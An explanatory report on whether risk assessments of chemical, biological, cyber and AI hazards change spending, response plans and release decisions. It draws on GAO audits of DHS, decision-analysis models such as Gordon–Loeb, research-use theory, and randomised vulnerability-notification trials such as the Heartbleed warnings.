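# Whether risk assessments change spending, response plans and release decisions for chemical, biological, cyber and AI hazards

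## What it takes for a risk assessment to change a decision

By January 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had spent at least $70 million on more than 20 assessments of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress, and its report *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012) shows a direct effect from these assessments on only 2 of 12 response plans.

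Governments and companies commission risk assessments of nerve agents, laboratory pathogens, software flaws and AI models. They justify the cost on the grounds that the assessments should lead to better decisions. Whether they do is an empirical question that is harder to answer than it looks. Most of the public evidence on government programmes comes from the United States, so the answers may not apply to countries with different budget and audit rules.

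### The parts of an assessment and the decisions at issue

A risk assessment is a structured judgement of how likely a harm is and how large it would be. The DHS *Risk Lexicon* (2010) defines risk assessment partly by its purpose, which is to set priorities, compare courses of action and inform decisions. An assessment has three parts. Threat assessment identifies who or what could cause the harm. For a deliberate attack, analysts usually express the threat as the likelihood that an adversary attempts it, given both intent and ability. Vulnerability assessment estimates the likelihood that an attempted attack would succeed. Consequence assessment estimates the deaths, costs or other damage that would follow.

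The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), which Congress requested, illustrates the three parts with a flood. The threat is the flow of the river, expressed as the yearly chance that it exceeds a given volume. The vulnerability is the chance that the levee fails when the water reaches a given height. The consequence is the damage to the buildings behind it. If, to use invented figures, a dangerous flow has a 1 in 100 chance of occurring in any year, the levee would fail one time in five, and the damage would come to $500 million, then multiplying the three gives an expected loss of $1 million a year, which a city can compare with the price of a higher levee.

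The committee accepted that risk depends on threat, vulnerability and consequence, or R = f(T, V, C), but rejected the product R = T × V × C for terrorism. Raising a levee does not change the rainfall, but barriers around one government building may lead an attacker to choose the unprotected one next door, which DHS calls threat shifting. The threat then depends on the vulnerability, so a planner who assumes the threat stays fixed when guards are added will overestimate how much the guards reduce risk.

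Different offices may produce the parts of a risk assessment. GAO's *National Preparedness* (2011) describes how the US health department uses threat assessments from DHS to model the public-health consequences of an attack. The assessment of a pathogen may therefore consist of two documents, which the two departments produce on separate timetables.

Three kinds of decision are at issue here. Response plans set out who does what after an attack or an accident. Spending decisions cover vaccines, detectors, staff and grants. Permission decisions determine whether a plant may store a chemical, a laboratory may run an experiment or a company may release a product. AI developers publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies on testing their most capable models for severe risks and acting on the results. These frameworks mostly concern permission. Acting on bad news is easier for some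 of these decisions than for others. A planner can change a figure in a document in an afternoon, but a buyer has to take the money from something else, and refusing permission holds up people who are waiting to go ahead.

### From finding to action

For a finding to change any of these decisions, somebody has to make the assessment, and somebody with authority has to receive and understand it. A rule or an established practice has to determine what follows from that kind of finding. There has to be money and staff to carry out the response, and somebody has to check afterwards that it happened.

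A risk assessment may be too unreliable to guide a decision. Apart from its work on natural disasters, the National Research Council committee found no DHS risk analysis method yet adequate for supporting decisions, because nobody had tested the methods' validity or reliability. The department's bioterrorism model needed far more expert estimates than the limited knowledge of the subject could support. A sound assessment may also answer the wrong question. In *The Path Forward*, the closing chapter of the same National Academies review, the committee wrote that a risk analysis should help a decision-maker tell the options apart. A ranking of twenty pathogens by danger does not help an official choose between a vaccine and a network of air samplers. The results also depend on which harms analysts count. Terrorism tends to rank well below natural hazards and accidents if they count only deaths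 and financial loss, but the committee pointed out that this leaves out the social costs of terror.

A good assessment then has to reach people who can use it. *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization* (Landry, Amara and Lamari, 2001) is the best-known attempt to find where research fails to reach practice. It surveyed 1,129 Canadian social scientists by post and concluded that the main barrier is the first step, sending the results to the practitioners concerned. The respondents were academics describing their own work. A commissioned assessment has a customer from the outset, so this barrier probably matters less, although GAO met DHS planners who had not known that the assessments existed.

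Officials can receive a risk assessment without fully understanding it. For two of the models it reviewed, the National Academies committee was not sure that the department's leaders fully understood the assumptions, the data or how to use the output. Contractors had developed much of the modelling, some of it was proprietary, and the department had few analysts of its own. Officials in that position cannot change an assumption to see how the result changes, so they can only accept the contractor's number or set it aside.

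Often, a finding does not oblige anyone to do anything in particular. An official's habit of consulting assessments can work well for years, then end when that official leaves. A formal link, meaning a written rule that ties a named decision to a named assessment, lasts longer, but it may require only that officials consider the assessment. DHS distinguishes risk-based decisions, in which the assessment is the main basis, from risk-informed decisions, in which officials weigh it alongside other factors, such as logistics. Its guidance asks for risk-informed planning and spending. That standard is sensible because risk is rarely the only thing that matters, but almost any decision can meet it, including one that would have been the same without an assessment.

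Risk assessments most obviously fail to change decisions when there is no money or staff to act on them. A city may accept that it needs more hospital beds and have no budget for them. The need to check decisions against the assessment is easier to overlook. Federal guidance on protecting infrastructure says a risk assessment should be documented, reproducible, defensible and complete. The National Research Council committee found that most of the work it examined did not meet these criteria, including the one for documentation. Without a record of what the analysts concluded and why, an inspector can't tell whether the later decision followed from the assessment.

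Some researchers distrust step-by-step models like this one. Davies and Nutley (2015), in *Guidance in the Development of New Empirical Research*, criticise the assumption that a single decision-maker starts with a question, looks for evidence, weighs it and applies it. They prefer to build on the work of Carol Weiss, who argued in 1977 that officials use research less to find solutions than to orient themselves to a problem. Conaway, who recommends Weiss's article after a career between research and policy, thinks this indirect use is probably far more common than direct use. The criticism describes fairly how offices work, and a chain of five links will miss what an official absorbed over several years of briefings. But the chain does help locate where an assessment failed to influence a decision, and it fits a commissioned assessment with a named customer better than it fits academic research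 in general.

### Four degrees of influence

Four steps are enough to sort cases by how far the assessment got toward changing a decision. In a hypothetical city, tank cars of chlorine stand overnight in a rail yard. The city's emergency plan allows for 200 casualties. Analysts working for the state estimate that one ruptured car would send 900 people to hospital.

- *Unused.* The planners have never heard of the estimate. They reissue the plan in June with the figure of 200.
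- *Background reading.* The planners read the estimate, talk about it at two meetings and say later that it gave them a better feel for the hazard. The plan still has 200 in it, and nothing on file connects the estimate with any line of the text.
- *Traceable influence.* The planners replace 200 with 900, cite the estimate as the reason and add two hospitals to the call list. Anybody who lays the two editions side by side can see what changed and why.
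- *Binding trigger.* A state regulation forbids the railway to park loaded cars within a mile of housing once an official estimate passes 500 casualties. At 900 the cars have to go, whatever the railway or the mayor would prefer.

The scale has a forerunner in the ladder that Landry and colleagues put to their respondents, which rises from transmission through cognition, reference, effort and influence to application. Citing an assessment counts as reference, two steps below influence. That placement is right, because an official can cite an assessment to show diligence or to defend a choice already made. Such symbolic use looks very similar to traceable influence in written records. In the rail yard case, a plan that cites the estimate on its first page but keeps 200 in its tables has used the assessment only as background reading.

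Unlike the other steps, a binding trigger is a rule, and somebody still has to check the yard to see whether the cars have moved. It also makes the decision depend heavily on one number. The National Research Council committee noted that an uncertainty of a factor of 3 to 10, or more, is not unusual even in mature fields. If the chlorine estimate could be wrong by a factor of three either way, the true figure lies between 300 and 2,700, a range that includes the threshold of 500. The railway then has good reason to dispute the estimate, and the analysts know before they start which result would lead to a dispute.

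### Why influence is hard to prove

In the strictest kind of use, which Landry and colleagues call instrumental, knowledge leads people to a decision they would not have made otherwise. This is hard to establish because nobody can observe the plan a city would have written without the risk assessment.

Secrecy makes it even harder to tell whether assessments of these hazards influenced decisions. An assessment of how a terrorist might spread anthrax is usually classified, and so is much of the response to it. Even the 2012 audit is the public version of a classified report. Outsiders who find no evidence of influence may just lack access to the documents that contain it.

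Agencies often have no record of how an assessment affected a decision. Officials may sincerely remember that it shaped their thinking but have no memo or marked-up draft to show for it. GAO ran into this repeatedly and declined to count what it could not verify. That is the right rule for an auditor, but it means that a low count of proven cases is only a minimum estimate of the assessments' real influence.

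Several causes also tend to occur together. The anthrax letters of 2001 pushed the US government to develop new response plans and capabilities, and the programme of CBRN assessments was built up over the same years. If a plan changed in 2006, the cause may have been the assessment, the memory of the letters, a new director or a larger budget. Comparing many organisations that came under a rule with others that did not, or the same organisations before and after, can show that the rule made a difference on average, even if no single organisation's records prove it.

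An assessment may be useful even when it confirms an existing plan. Suppose the state's analysts had estimated 210 chlorine casualties. The planners would have kept their figure of 200, and the record would look the same as if nobody had read the estimate. But the assessment might still have been useful if an estimate of 900 would have led them to rewrite the plan. To find out, someone has to ask the planners what result would change their minds, preferably before they see the estimate. Agreement between a plan and an assessment proves little by itself, since the same few experts may have advised on both.

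### Used, changed, better

People who ask whether an assessment "made a difference" often combine three questions: whether anyone used it, whether using it changed the decision, and whether the new decision was better than the one it replaced. Decision-makers can use an assessment without changing their decision, or change their decision without improving it.

The answers to these questions can differ widely for the same assessment, as they do for the DHS bioterrorism assessment. In 2008 a National Research Council committee advised that nobody should base decisions on it until the department had corrected its faults. Two years later, the council judged the department's corrections to be incremental and advised only low confidence in most of its risk analyses. An audit would record that an official who set the bioterrorism assessment aside in 2009 had not used it, even though that official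 was following the best scientific advice available. Rewriting a plan around the assessment would count as a success on the first two questions and perhaps as a mistake on the third.

The third question has the least evidence because large chemical and biological attacks are too rare for analysts to compare their predictions with what later happened. Secrecy and poor filing have little to do with it. Analysts can make that comparison for floods, which is partly why the committee thought DHS's models of natural hazards were close to the state of the art. If the invented city buys enough equipment for 900 casualties and no tank car ever ruptures, nobody will learn whether 900 was the right number. Outsiders can still judge whether the decision was reasonable given what people knew when they made it. For more common harms, such as software flaws, they can also judge whether the people responsible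 fixed the problem sooner than they otherwise would have.

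## What theory predicts about when assessments are used

In decision analysis, the formal study of choice under uncertainty, an assessment is worth buying only if some result it could produce would lead the buyer to choose differently. Stanford University's *Value-of-Information*, a teaching slide, states that information has no value to people who will not change their decision.

Suppose an official can buy only one countermeasure, against either agent A or agent B. An attack with either agent would cause 100 units of harm, all of which the countermeasure for that agent would prevent. The chance of an attack is 2% for A and 1% for B. The official should buy the countermeasure for A, which leaves an expected harm of 1 unit from B.

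Before buying, the official can commission an assessment of B. There is a 0.3 probability that the analysts will raise B's chance to 3%, and a 0.7 probability that they will lower it to one seventh of 1%. (The two results average to the original 1%, as they should if that estimate was fair.) If the chance goes up, the official buys the countermeasure for B and leaves A uncovered, with an expected loss of 2. If it goes down, the official stays with A, and the expected loss from B is one seventh of a unit. The expected loss with the assessment is therefore 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1/7 = 0.7, compared with 1 without it. The assessment is worth 0.3 units, and the official should pay no more than that for it.

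All of that value comes from bad news, when the assessment puts B at 3%. This happens three times in ten, and switching to B then cuts the expected loss from 3 to 2. If the official has already signed the contract for A, the assessment is worth nothing, however accurate it is. If the official acts on bad news only half the time, the assessment is worth 0.15. An assessment that could never raise B above 1.9% would also be worthless for this purchase, because A would always remain the better buy.

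If agencies behave this way, they will commission assessments before their budgets close, and mostly for choices where the options are nearly even. Most of these assessments will leave the choice unchanged. An auditor reviewing ten purchases like this one should expect about three to have changed, so a low count of changed decisions is compatible with sensible use. A count near zero, over many assessments of choices that were still open, is much harder to reconcile with sensible use.

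The example treats a loss of 100 units as exactly a hundred times as bad as a loss of one. Without a simplification like this, even the value of an assessment is harder to determine. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* compares the most a buyer would pay for information with the gain in expected utility from having it. Within a single decision, these two measures are guaranteed to rank sources of information the same way only if the buyer's utility function is linear or exponential.

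### Why a ranking cannot set a budget

Many assessments end in a ranking of hazards, which doesn't show what a buyer most needs to know: how much risk a given sum would remove. Suppose a chemical store has an expected loss of $30 million a year from floods and $8 million from thefts. The first $1 million spent on flood work would remove a tenth of the flood risk, or $3 million. Each $1 million spent on locks and guards would halve the remaining theft risk. The first $1 million should therefore go on locks and guards, where it would remove $4 million, although a buyer following the ranking would spend it on floods. The second should go on flood work, because another $1 million spent on locks and guards would remove only $2 million more.

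An official who gets only a ranking of risks can either spend in rank order and waste money, or work out the missing figures from other sources. In the second case, the ranking will seem to have had little influence, which is appropriate.

The usual tool for ranking hazards is the risk matrix, a coloured table that turns ratings of likelihood and severity into a priority. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2008) observed that national and international standards had encouraged many organisations to adopt matrices, although little rigorous research had tested whether they improve decisions. One limitation he identified, according to the consultant Talbot (2018), is that a matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

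In an invented example, a matrix labels any yearly chance between 10% and 50% "medium" and any damage between $1 million and $10 million "moderate". An 11% chance of losing $1.1 million then falls in the same cell as a 49% chance of losing $9.9 million, although the expected losses differ by a factor of forty. A matrix can also rank a smaller expected loss above a larger one. A typical colour scheme makes a 9% chance of losing $100 million ("low" and "major") amber and a 51% chance of losing $9.9 million ("high" and "moderate") red, although the first has an expected loss of $9 million and the second about $5 million. This error is most likely to affect rare and very damaging events, which include most of the hazards in this report.

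Talbot thinks risk matrices keep a workshop on track, make priorities more consistent and present complicated data at a glance. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), which is hostile to matrices, concedes that they are simple to use and that people favour them most when they have little or no data. These strengths are useful in a meeting but don't help anyone divide a budget, so matrices can be expected to appear in meeting minutes more often than they affect spending.

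### When the attacker adapts

In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (2008), Cox argued that the formula's limitations can undermine its use as a guide to allocating money. His examples included a DHS framework for protecting critical assets.

The three factors may be correlated, which can make the formula rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose a depot's gate is open half the time, and an attack would succeed only when it is open. With a 10% chance of an attack and an average vulnerability of 50%, the formula gives a 5% chance of a successful attack. But attackers who watch the gate will come only when it is open, so the true chance is 10%. A second depot with the same 10% threat and a constant vulnerability of 70% scores 7%. The formula therefore ranks the second depot as the greater risk, although a successful attack is more likely at the first.

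The threat shifting that worried the National Research Council committee can change which purchase is best, as well as how much good it does. Suppose attackers will strike either a stadium, where a successful attack would cost $100 million, or a station, where it would cost $80 million. Half of all attempts succeed, and the attackers pick the target with the higher expected loss, which is the stadium at $50 million. The city can afford either guards, who would cut the chance of success at the stadium to 10%, or hospital equipment, which would cut the damage at either place by a quarter.

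Once guards surround the stadium, the attackers go to the station, where the expected loss is $40 million, so the guards remove only $10 million of risk. With the equipment in place, the attackers still prefer the stadium, where the expected loss is $37.5 million, so the equipment removes $12.5 million and is the better buy. A planner who assumes the attackers won't change targets will also estimate $12.5 million for the equipment, but will credit the guards with removing $40 million.

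*Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, a trade-press report from SecurityInfoWatch, quotes Cox's description of his proposed alternative, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence before choosing one. The method needs a believable account of what the attackers want, which may be no easier to get than a probability. Still, officials who decline to base spending on a multiplied score may have understood the problem better than the analysts who sent it. Similarly, those who set aside the DHS bioterrorism assessment were following the committee's advice.

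### How much to spend: the Gordon–Loeb model

The best-known attempt to get from an assessment to a sum of money comes from computer security. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, considered a firm that protects one set of information, such as a customer list. Let L be the loss from a breach multiplied by the probability that somebody attempts one. Let v be the vulnerability, the probability that an attempt succeeds with no new spending, so that the expected loss is vL. If the firm spends a further z dollars, the probability of success falls to S(z, v). The firm chooses z to maximise its expected net benefit:

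[v − S(z, v)]L − z

The term in brackets is the fall in the probability of a breach, so the expression is the expected loss avoided minus the money spent. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar lowers S by less than the one before. The firm should stop spending when the last dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar.

The best z depends on the shape of S. They analyzed two classes of function, v/(αz + 1)^β and v^(αz + 1), in which α and β measure how productive the spending is. For both classes, they proved that the best z is below vL/e, or about 37% of the expected loss.

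In one of their cases, L is $400,000, α is 0.00001 and β is 1. With a vulnerability of 0.5 (they print 0.52, but their figures fit 0.5), the expected loss is $200,000 and the firm should spend $41,421, or 20.7% of that loss. This lowers the probability of a breach from 50% to about 35%. Spending $100,000 would lower it to 25%, but would reduce the expected loss by the same $100,000, so the firm would gain nothing.

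A firm should not always spend the most on its most vulnerable system. In the second class of functions, highly vulnerable information is very expensive to protect, and with the same L and α the firm should spend only when vulnerability is between about 0.1 and 0.7. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) makes a similar point with an invented appliance maker that owns several databases worth $100 million each. One has an 80% chance of a breach and another has a 20% chance. The first $1 million spent on the more vulnerable database cuts its expected loss from $80 million to $10 million, but returns then fall so quickly that the company should spend only $3 million on it, compared with $4 million on the safer one.

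According to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), the 37% limit depends on S being log-convex. This means that the percentage of the remaining risk that each extra dollar removes never grows. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson looked at threats that a firm can eliminate completely for a fixed price, where the last dollars remove a growing share of the remaining risk. He built examples that meet all of Gordon and Loeb's stated conditions but have optimal spending close to 50% of the expected loss. When he relaxed one technical condition, optimal spending came close to 100%.

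The limit also counts only the firm's own losses. If the breach in the $400,000 case would cost customers and suppliers as much again, L doubles, and the best level of spending rises from $41,421 for the firm alone to $100,000 for everyone together. That is half of the firm's own expected loss, so a firm that kept to the 37% rule would spend too little from the public's point of view.

Gordon and Loeb also explicitly assume that the firm is risk-neutral, that it already has some security and so faces no new fixed costs, and that nothing it does alters the threat. Cox disputes the last assumption. They exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets, so the 37% figure is not a sound basis for a smallpox vaccine budget. Even for an ordinary company, an assessment of threat and vulnerability supplies L and v but not S, and Willemson sees no reason to assume that either of the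 two classes matches any real system. If executives do budget this way, they must be getting S from another source, and interviewing them is the obvious way to identify it.

### Assessments as signals and symbols

Organisation theorists have long doubted the assumption, shared by all of these models, that people want information because it helps them choose. Martha Feldman and James March argued in a 1981 paper on information as signal and symbol, summarised by the management blog Eight to Late (2012), that decision-makers may put great effort into gathering information and then ignore it when they choose. In a culture that associates good management with careful analysis, commissioning a long report signals competence whether or not anyone reads it.

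If Feldman and March are right, agencies will commission the most assessments where outsiders watch most closely, even if the choice has already been made. Officials will request new studies without having read the old ones, and will publicize how many they have commissioned. Decision analysis instead predicts that agencies will commission assessments while a choice is open and stop once the contract is signed. Comparing the dates of contracts and reports would help show which account is right.

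In *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, Carol Weiss (1979) described seven meanings of research use in policymaking, which later writers usually reduce to three. Instrumental use means acting directly on a finding, and conceptual use means coming to understand the problem differently. Symbolic use includes defending a decision already made and pointing to unfinished research as a reason to delay action.

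Each kind of use should leave different evidence. Instrumental use should produce a traceable change soon after the assessment arrives. Conceptual use is slower and more diffuse. Officials start to ask about a hazard they used to leave out, in decisions the analysts never considered, and probably without citing anything. In symbolic use, officials add the citation after making the decision and quote the findings that suit them, and rival offices may cite the same report for opposite conclusions.

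The sociologist Lee Clarke went further in *Mission Improbable*, arguing that some plans are purely symbolic. He examined preparations for nuclear meltdowns, giant oil spills and nuclear war, and called them "fantasy documents", plans that have no chance of working but reassure the organisation and the public that somebody is in control. In a favourable review, Guillén (2001) also described this as unrealistic planning to reassure various constituencies. *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, from Clarke's publisher, the University of Chicago Press, presents the Gulf of Mexico oil spill as a case of the book's predictions coming true. A spill that overwhelmed its plan fits the theory, but it would also fit a plan made in good faith that was too small. People who look for cases after a disaster will also miss the plans that worked.

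A plan can be tested more fairly without waiting for a disaster. If it is a fantasy document, there will be fewer beds, boats and trained crews than it lists, and nobody will have asked their owners whether the plan could rely on them. The planners will avoid realistic exercises, or leave the plan unchanged when exercises go badly. A new assessment may change the casualty figure, but it won't lead anyone to buy anything. In the chlorine city, an inspector could phone the two hospitals on the revised call list and ask whether they had heard of the plan.

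Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, applied the idea to reports written after disasters. He argued that officials often produce these reports to prove that somebody in authority has "done something", and that it is hard to test whether anybody learned. One sign of a failure to learn would be the same recommendation reappearing, nearly word for word, after the next disaster.

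Audits are supposed to catch risk assessments done only for show, but they may become a formality too. In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*, Power argued that political demands for accountability and control had caused an explosion of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s. If his argument holds for risk assessments, inspectors will check that an organisation has a current one in the approved format, because that is easy to check, and will seldom ask whether the risk fell. Compliance rates will then rise while accidents or breaches stay where they were, and the usual response to a failure will be another layer of checking. Power's diagnosis is contested, and Maltby (2007) rejects it in *There is no such thing as audit society*. Anyone with figures for both compliance and breaches can test the prediction for software flaws, where failures are common enough to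 count.

### Why weak forms of use can still matter

An assessment that changes no decision this year may still be useful if it brings a neglected hazard to an official's attention, because the official may then consider that hazard in each later budget. The calculation with agents A and B misses this benefit because it covers only one purchase and starts with both agents already on the list. Conaway values this indirect use but warns that it is much harder to observe. Agencies can also use it as an excuse, since they can claim that any unread report shaped people's thinking. The claim is credible when somebody can point to a hazard that was missing from the agenda before the assessment and stayed on it afterwards.

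Even an assessment commissioned purely for show leaves a record. The report estimating 900 casualties stays on file, and after an accident a court, a legislator or a journalist can ask why the city kept planning for 200. An official who expects that question has a reason to act on the estimate, or at least to record why they didn't. Power's later work on the audit trail, the records outsiders can use to check what an organisation did, allows for such an effect. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) treats the trail as a formative process, meaning that keeping it helps to shape the organisation.

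The record has this effect only if the finding is specific enough to contradict the decision and somebody with power over the official can obtain it. Both conditions are less likely to be met when the assessment is classified. Officials also have a reason to keep findings vague when outsiders can read them, because nobody can use a report that calls a city's chlorine risk "significant" to show that the city made the wrong decision.

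## Experiments and interviews with the people who decide

Security researchers can sometimes observe what organisations would have done without an assessment. They scan the internet for machines with a known flaw, warn a random half of the operators, and scan again to see which machines still have it. Each warning is a very small risk assessment that covers one fault on the recipient's own network and usually carries no order or penalty. If the warned operators repair more machines than the others, the warning caused the difference.

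### The Heartbleed warnings

In April 2014 the maintainers of OpenSSL, an encryption library that many web servers use, disclosed the Heartbleed flaw. It let attackers remotely read a server's memory, including login details and cryptographic keys. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimated in *The Matter of Heartbleed* that 24–55% of popular encrypted websites had been vulnerable. The 500 most visited sites had all installed the fix within 48 hours, but patching elsewhere stalled after about two weeks, despite worldwide publicity.

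Three weeks after the disclosure, the researchers began emailing the operators of machines that were still vulnerable. They left out embedded devices because administrators probably could not repair many of them at the time. For the rest, they used the address that each network publishes for reporting abuse. They randomly divided about 4,600 of these contacts into two groups, emailing the first on 28 April and the second on 7 May. Each email listed the contact's vulnerable machines and linked to a recovery guide. The researchers counted a contact as having begun repairs once a scan found at least one listed machine fixed.

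After eight days, 39.5% of the warned contacts had begun repairs, compared with 26.8% of those still waiting for their email. That gap of 12.7 percentage points has a margin of error of about three points either way. The second group caught up after its own email, and both levelled off at around 57%, so more than two in five contacts had still not fixed a single listed machine. The warnings clearly sped up repairs, but no unwarned group remained after 7 May, so the trial can't show how many of those repairs would have happened without a warning.

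Operators seem to have known about Heartbleed before the email arrived. All 17 who answered a follow-up survey said their organisations had already started repairs. They most often explained that they did not directly control the remaining machines, or that their own scans must have missed them. The sample is small and favourable, since all 17 had already sent friendly replies, and few security staff would want to admit missing such a well-known flaw. Still, their answers fit the timing of the repairs. General alarm had mostly stopped prompting repairs by the third week, and they resumed because operators received lists of specific vulnerable machines.

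Written replies were a poor guide to what the operators did. More than 77% of the contacts never answered, yet 59% of those who didn't answer had begun repairs within three weeks. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain* (2024) reports a trial with about 2,900 publishers, advertisers and advertising networks, in which only 14% of the recipients who read a warning replied by email. An auditor who counted only written acknowledgements would have missed most of the Heartbleed repairs. This supports treating GAO's low count of proven cases as a minimum.

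Many operators also completed only part of the repair. Attackers might already have copied a site's private key, so a careful operator had to replace the key and security certificate as well as the software. Of the sites still vulnerable 48 hours after the disclosure, only 10% replaced their certificates within the next month. Of those that did, 14% kept the old key, which made the replacement useless.

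### Better warnings, modest gains

Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016), in *You've Got Vulnerability*, tested whether better warnings would lead more people to fix exposed machines. They studied three kinds: industrial control systems reachable from the open internet; servers and routers whose firewalls blocked traffic over the older internet protocol but allowed it over the newer one, IPv6; and "amplifiers", which attackers use to multiply the traffic in denial-of-service attacks. Across about 12,000 contacts, the researchers varied who received the warning, how detailed it was and, for a few countries, its language. They then scanned the machines for several weeks and counted a contact as having acted if it fixed at least one.

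A detailed email sent directly to the network's own abuse contact worked best. After two weeks, the share of contacts who had acted was three times as high as without a warning for industrial control systems, and 2.4 times as high for the firewalls. But even the best type of warning got at most 18% of contacts to act, about 11 percentage points more than in the control group. The firewall result is weaker because the researchers had to warn everybody before a related paper came out, so they used repair rates from the weeks before the warnings instead of a control group.

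Most of the effect came in the first few days. A month later, the team sent a second email to a random half of the contacts who had received the detailed warning and done nothing, but that half made no more repairs than the other. For amplifiers, even the first warning had no significant effect. Several earlier campaigns had already targeted those machines, so the remaining operators were probably the least inclined to respond. An agency that keeps issuing warnings about the same hazard can expect diminishing returns for the same reason.

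Warnings sent through intermediaries did worse than direct contact. Li and colleagues asked US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, to pass some of the warnings on to its counterparts abroad. The repair rate for those contacts was statistically indistinguishable from the unwarned group's, and one national team said it had received nothing. Other researchers had more success by contacting 168 national response teams directly and publishing running totals so that each team could compare itself with the rest. *Don't Get Hijacked* (2024) reports that after three rounds of warnings, 98% of the vulnerable domains and 54% of the vulnerable nameservers (the machines that translate web addresses into numerical ones) had been repaired. Those percentages include any repairs that would have happened anyway, so they are not comparable with the 11 points that Li and colleagues measured.

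More recent trials also found that warnings work but that most recipients still do nothing. *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* (2024) tested three warnings, sent ten days apart, about malicious PDF files on other people's domains. About 30% of the files went offline, compared with 6% in the control group. *I believe it's incredibly difficult to fight against this flood of spam* (Hennig, Veit and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial on 581 German websites that attackers had altered to send visitors to fake pharmacies and similar sites. Warned owners repaired their sites significantly more often than unwarned ones, but 58% of the warned sites stayed compromised. Results did not differ significantly by whether the email came from a university, the hosting company or the federal cybersecurity office, or by whether it mentioned technical or reputational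 consequences. The team interviewed 42 owners who had not acted, and many said they had overlooked the email or dismissed it as spam.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs a pilot programme that warns organisations about flaws known to be used by ransomware gangs. *Cyber Hygiene Helps Organizations Mitigate Ransomware-Related Vulnerabilities* reports 1,754 warnings in 2023. In 852 cases, or 49%, later scans suggested that the owner had repaired, shielded or disconnected the device. CISA gives no figure for similar devices whose owners received no warning, so how much of the 49% the pilot caused is unknown. In the Heartbleed trial, more than a quarter of the contacts began repairs before their email arrived.

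### When ignoring a warning has a cost

Hosting companies can insist on repairs because their customers' websites run on their machines. *Behind the Curtain* (2025), a study of how these companies respond to warnings, found that many neither watch closely for abuse nor enforce repairs, partly because they believe their infrastructure can withstand whatever happens on a customer's site. In the Gordon–Loeb model, the company's loss L is small, so even an accurate warning gives it little reason to spend.

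In some trials, website owners had more to lose by ignoring a warning. In one that Hennig and colleagues review, researchers wrote to owners about a privacy fault, and repair rates ranged from 34% to 76% depending on the sender, the wording and whether the warning came by email or letter. Warnings that cited the law and came from a university's law group led to significantly more repairs than those from its computer scientists. In another trial, 90% of owners replaced one brand of security certificate within 40 days, whether or not they were warned. The researchers attributed this to publicity, but browsers were also about to stop trusting those certificates, so visitors to a site that kept one would soon have seen security alerts.

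Besides sending warnings, internet providers can quarantine customers by restricting their connection until the fault is fixed. *Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) compared quarantine with a warning alone and with no action among 1,688 home customers. Hennig and colleagues cite the study as evidence that quarantine raises repair rates. A medium-sized provider also tried quarantine on customers whose devices were infected with Mirai, malware that targets internet-connected household devices. Quarantine with a notice cleared 92% of infections within 14 days, while an email alone had no observable effect. Between 58% and 74% of infections disappeared without any notice, so a provider that only sent emails and then counted clean devices could have wrongly credited the emails.

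The plain emails resemble a rule that officials must consider an assessment, and the quarantine resembles a binding trigger. Government patching deadlines put the same pressure on whole agencies, although governments do not assign these deadlines at random.

### Officials and the size of a benefit

Experiments with officials in other fields have tested whether evidence changes what they believe and what they would pay for. *How Research Affects Policy* describes Hjort and colleagues' experiments with the leaders of Brazilian municipalities. In the first experiment, the researchers asked each leader how much an early childhood development programme would help children in their own municipality. They then presented findings from earlier randomised trials, which differed in location and sample size. The leaders wanted the research and changed their beliefs in response to it.

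US officials responded only weakly to how much good a programme does when they were asked to value it. *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, by the economists Toma and Bell, reports a survey experiment that the federal Office of Evaluation Sciences (OES) ran with 191 federal employees from 22 agencies between May and October 2021. A programme with 1% more impact received a valuation only about 0.33% higher (an elasticity of 0.33). At that rate, doubling a programme's impact would raise its valuation by about a quarter.

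Toma and Bell then tried two aids, one that placed programmes side by side and one that combined several features of a programme's impact into a single figure, the annual cost per person affected. The aids raised the elasticity by 0.20, so with them, doubling the impact would raise the valuation by about 44%. Because the aids only made the same information easier to compare, the improvement suggests that officials were insensitive to impact partly because programmes were hard to compare. Some insensitivity is reasonable, since a sceptical reader should discount a surprisingly large estimate. According to the World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?*, officials who knew the programme area well were more sensitive to impact, but those who reported experience with evaluation were not.

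If the planners in the chlorine city had the same elasticity, raising the casualty estimate 4.5-fold, from 200 to 900, would lead them to value protection about 1.6 times as highly, or about 2.2 times with the aids. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured the elasticity for disasters. The advice to show options side by side, in a common unit, probably does carry over, and would add information that a ranking of hazards leaves out. Confidence in the numbers is less likely to carry over, because the Brazilian leaders were reading trials of real programmes with measured results. Nobody can run four randomised trials of the response to an anthrax attack, so officials have better grounds for discounting the estimate.

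### What security teams give as their reasons

Nurse (2025), in *To Patch or Not to Patch*, reviewed academic and industry literature on why organisations do or don't install software patches. Common reasons for not patching include a lack of staff, time and money, and not knowing which machines the organisation owns. Many teams also receive more vulnerability findings than they can use. In one survey, 72% of respondents said they had not applied patches because it was hard to decide which to apply first. Standard severity scores help only partly, because teams still have to work out what each flaw means for their own systems.

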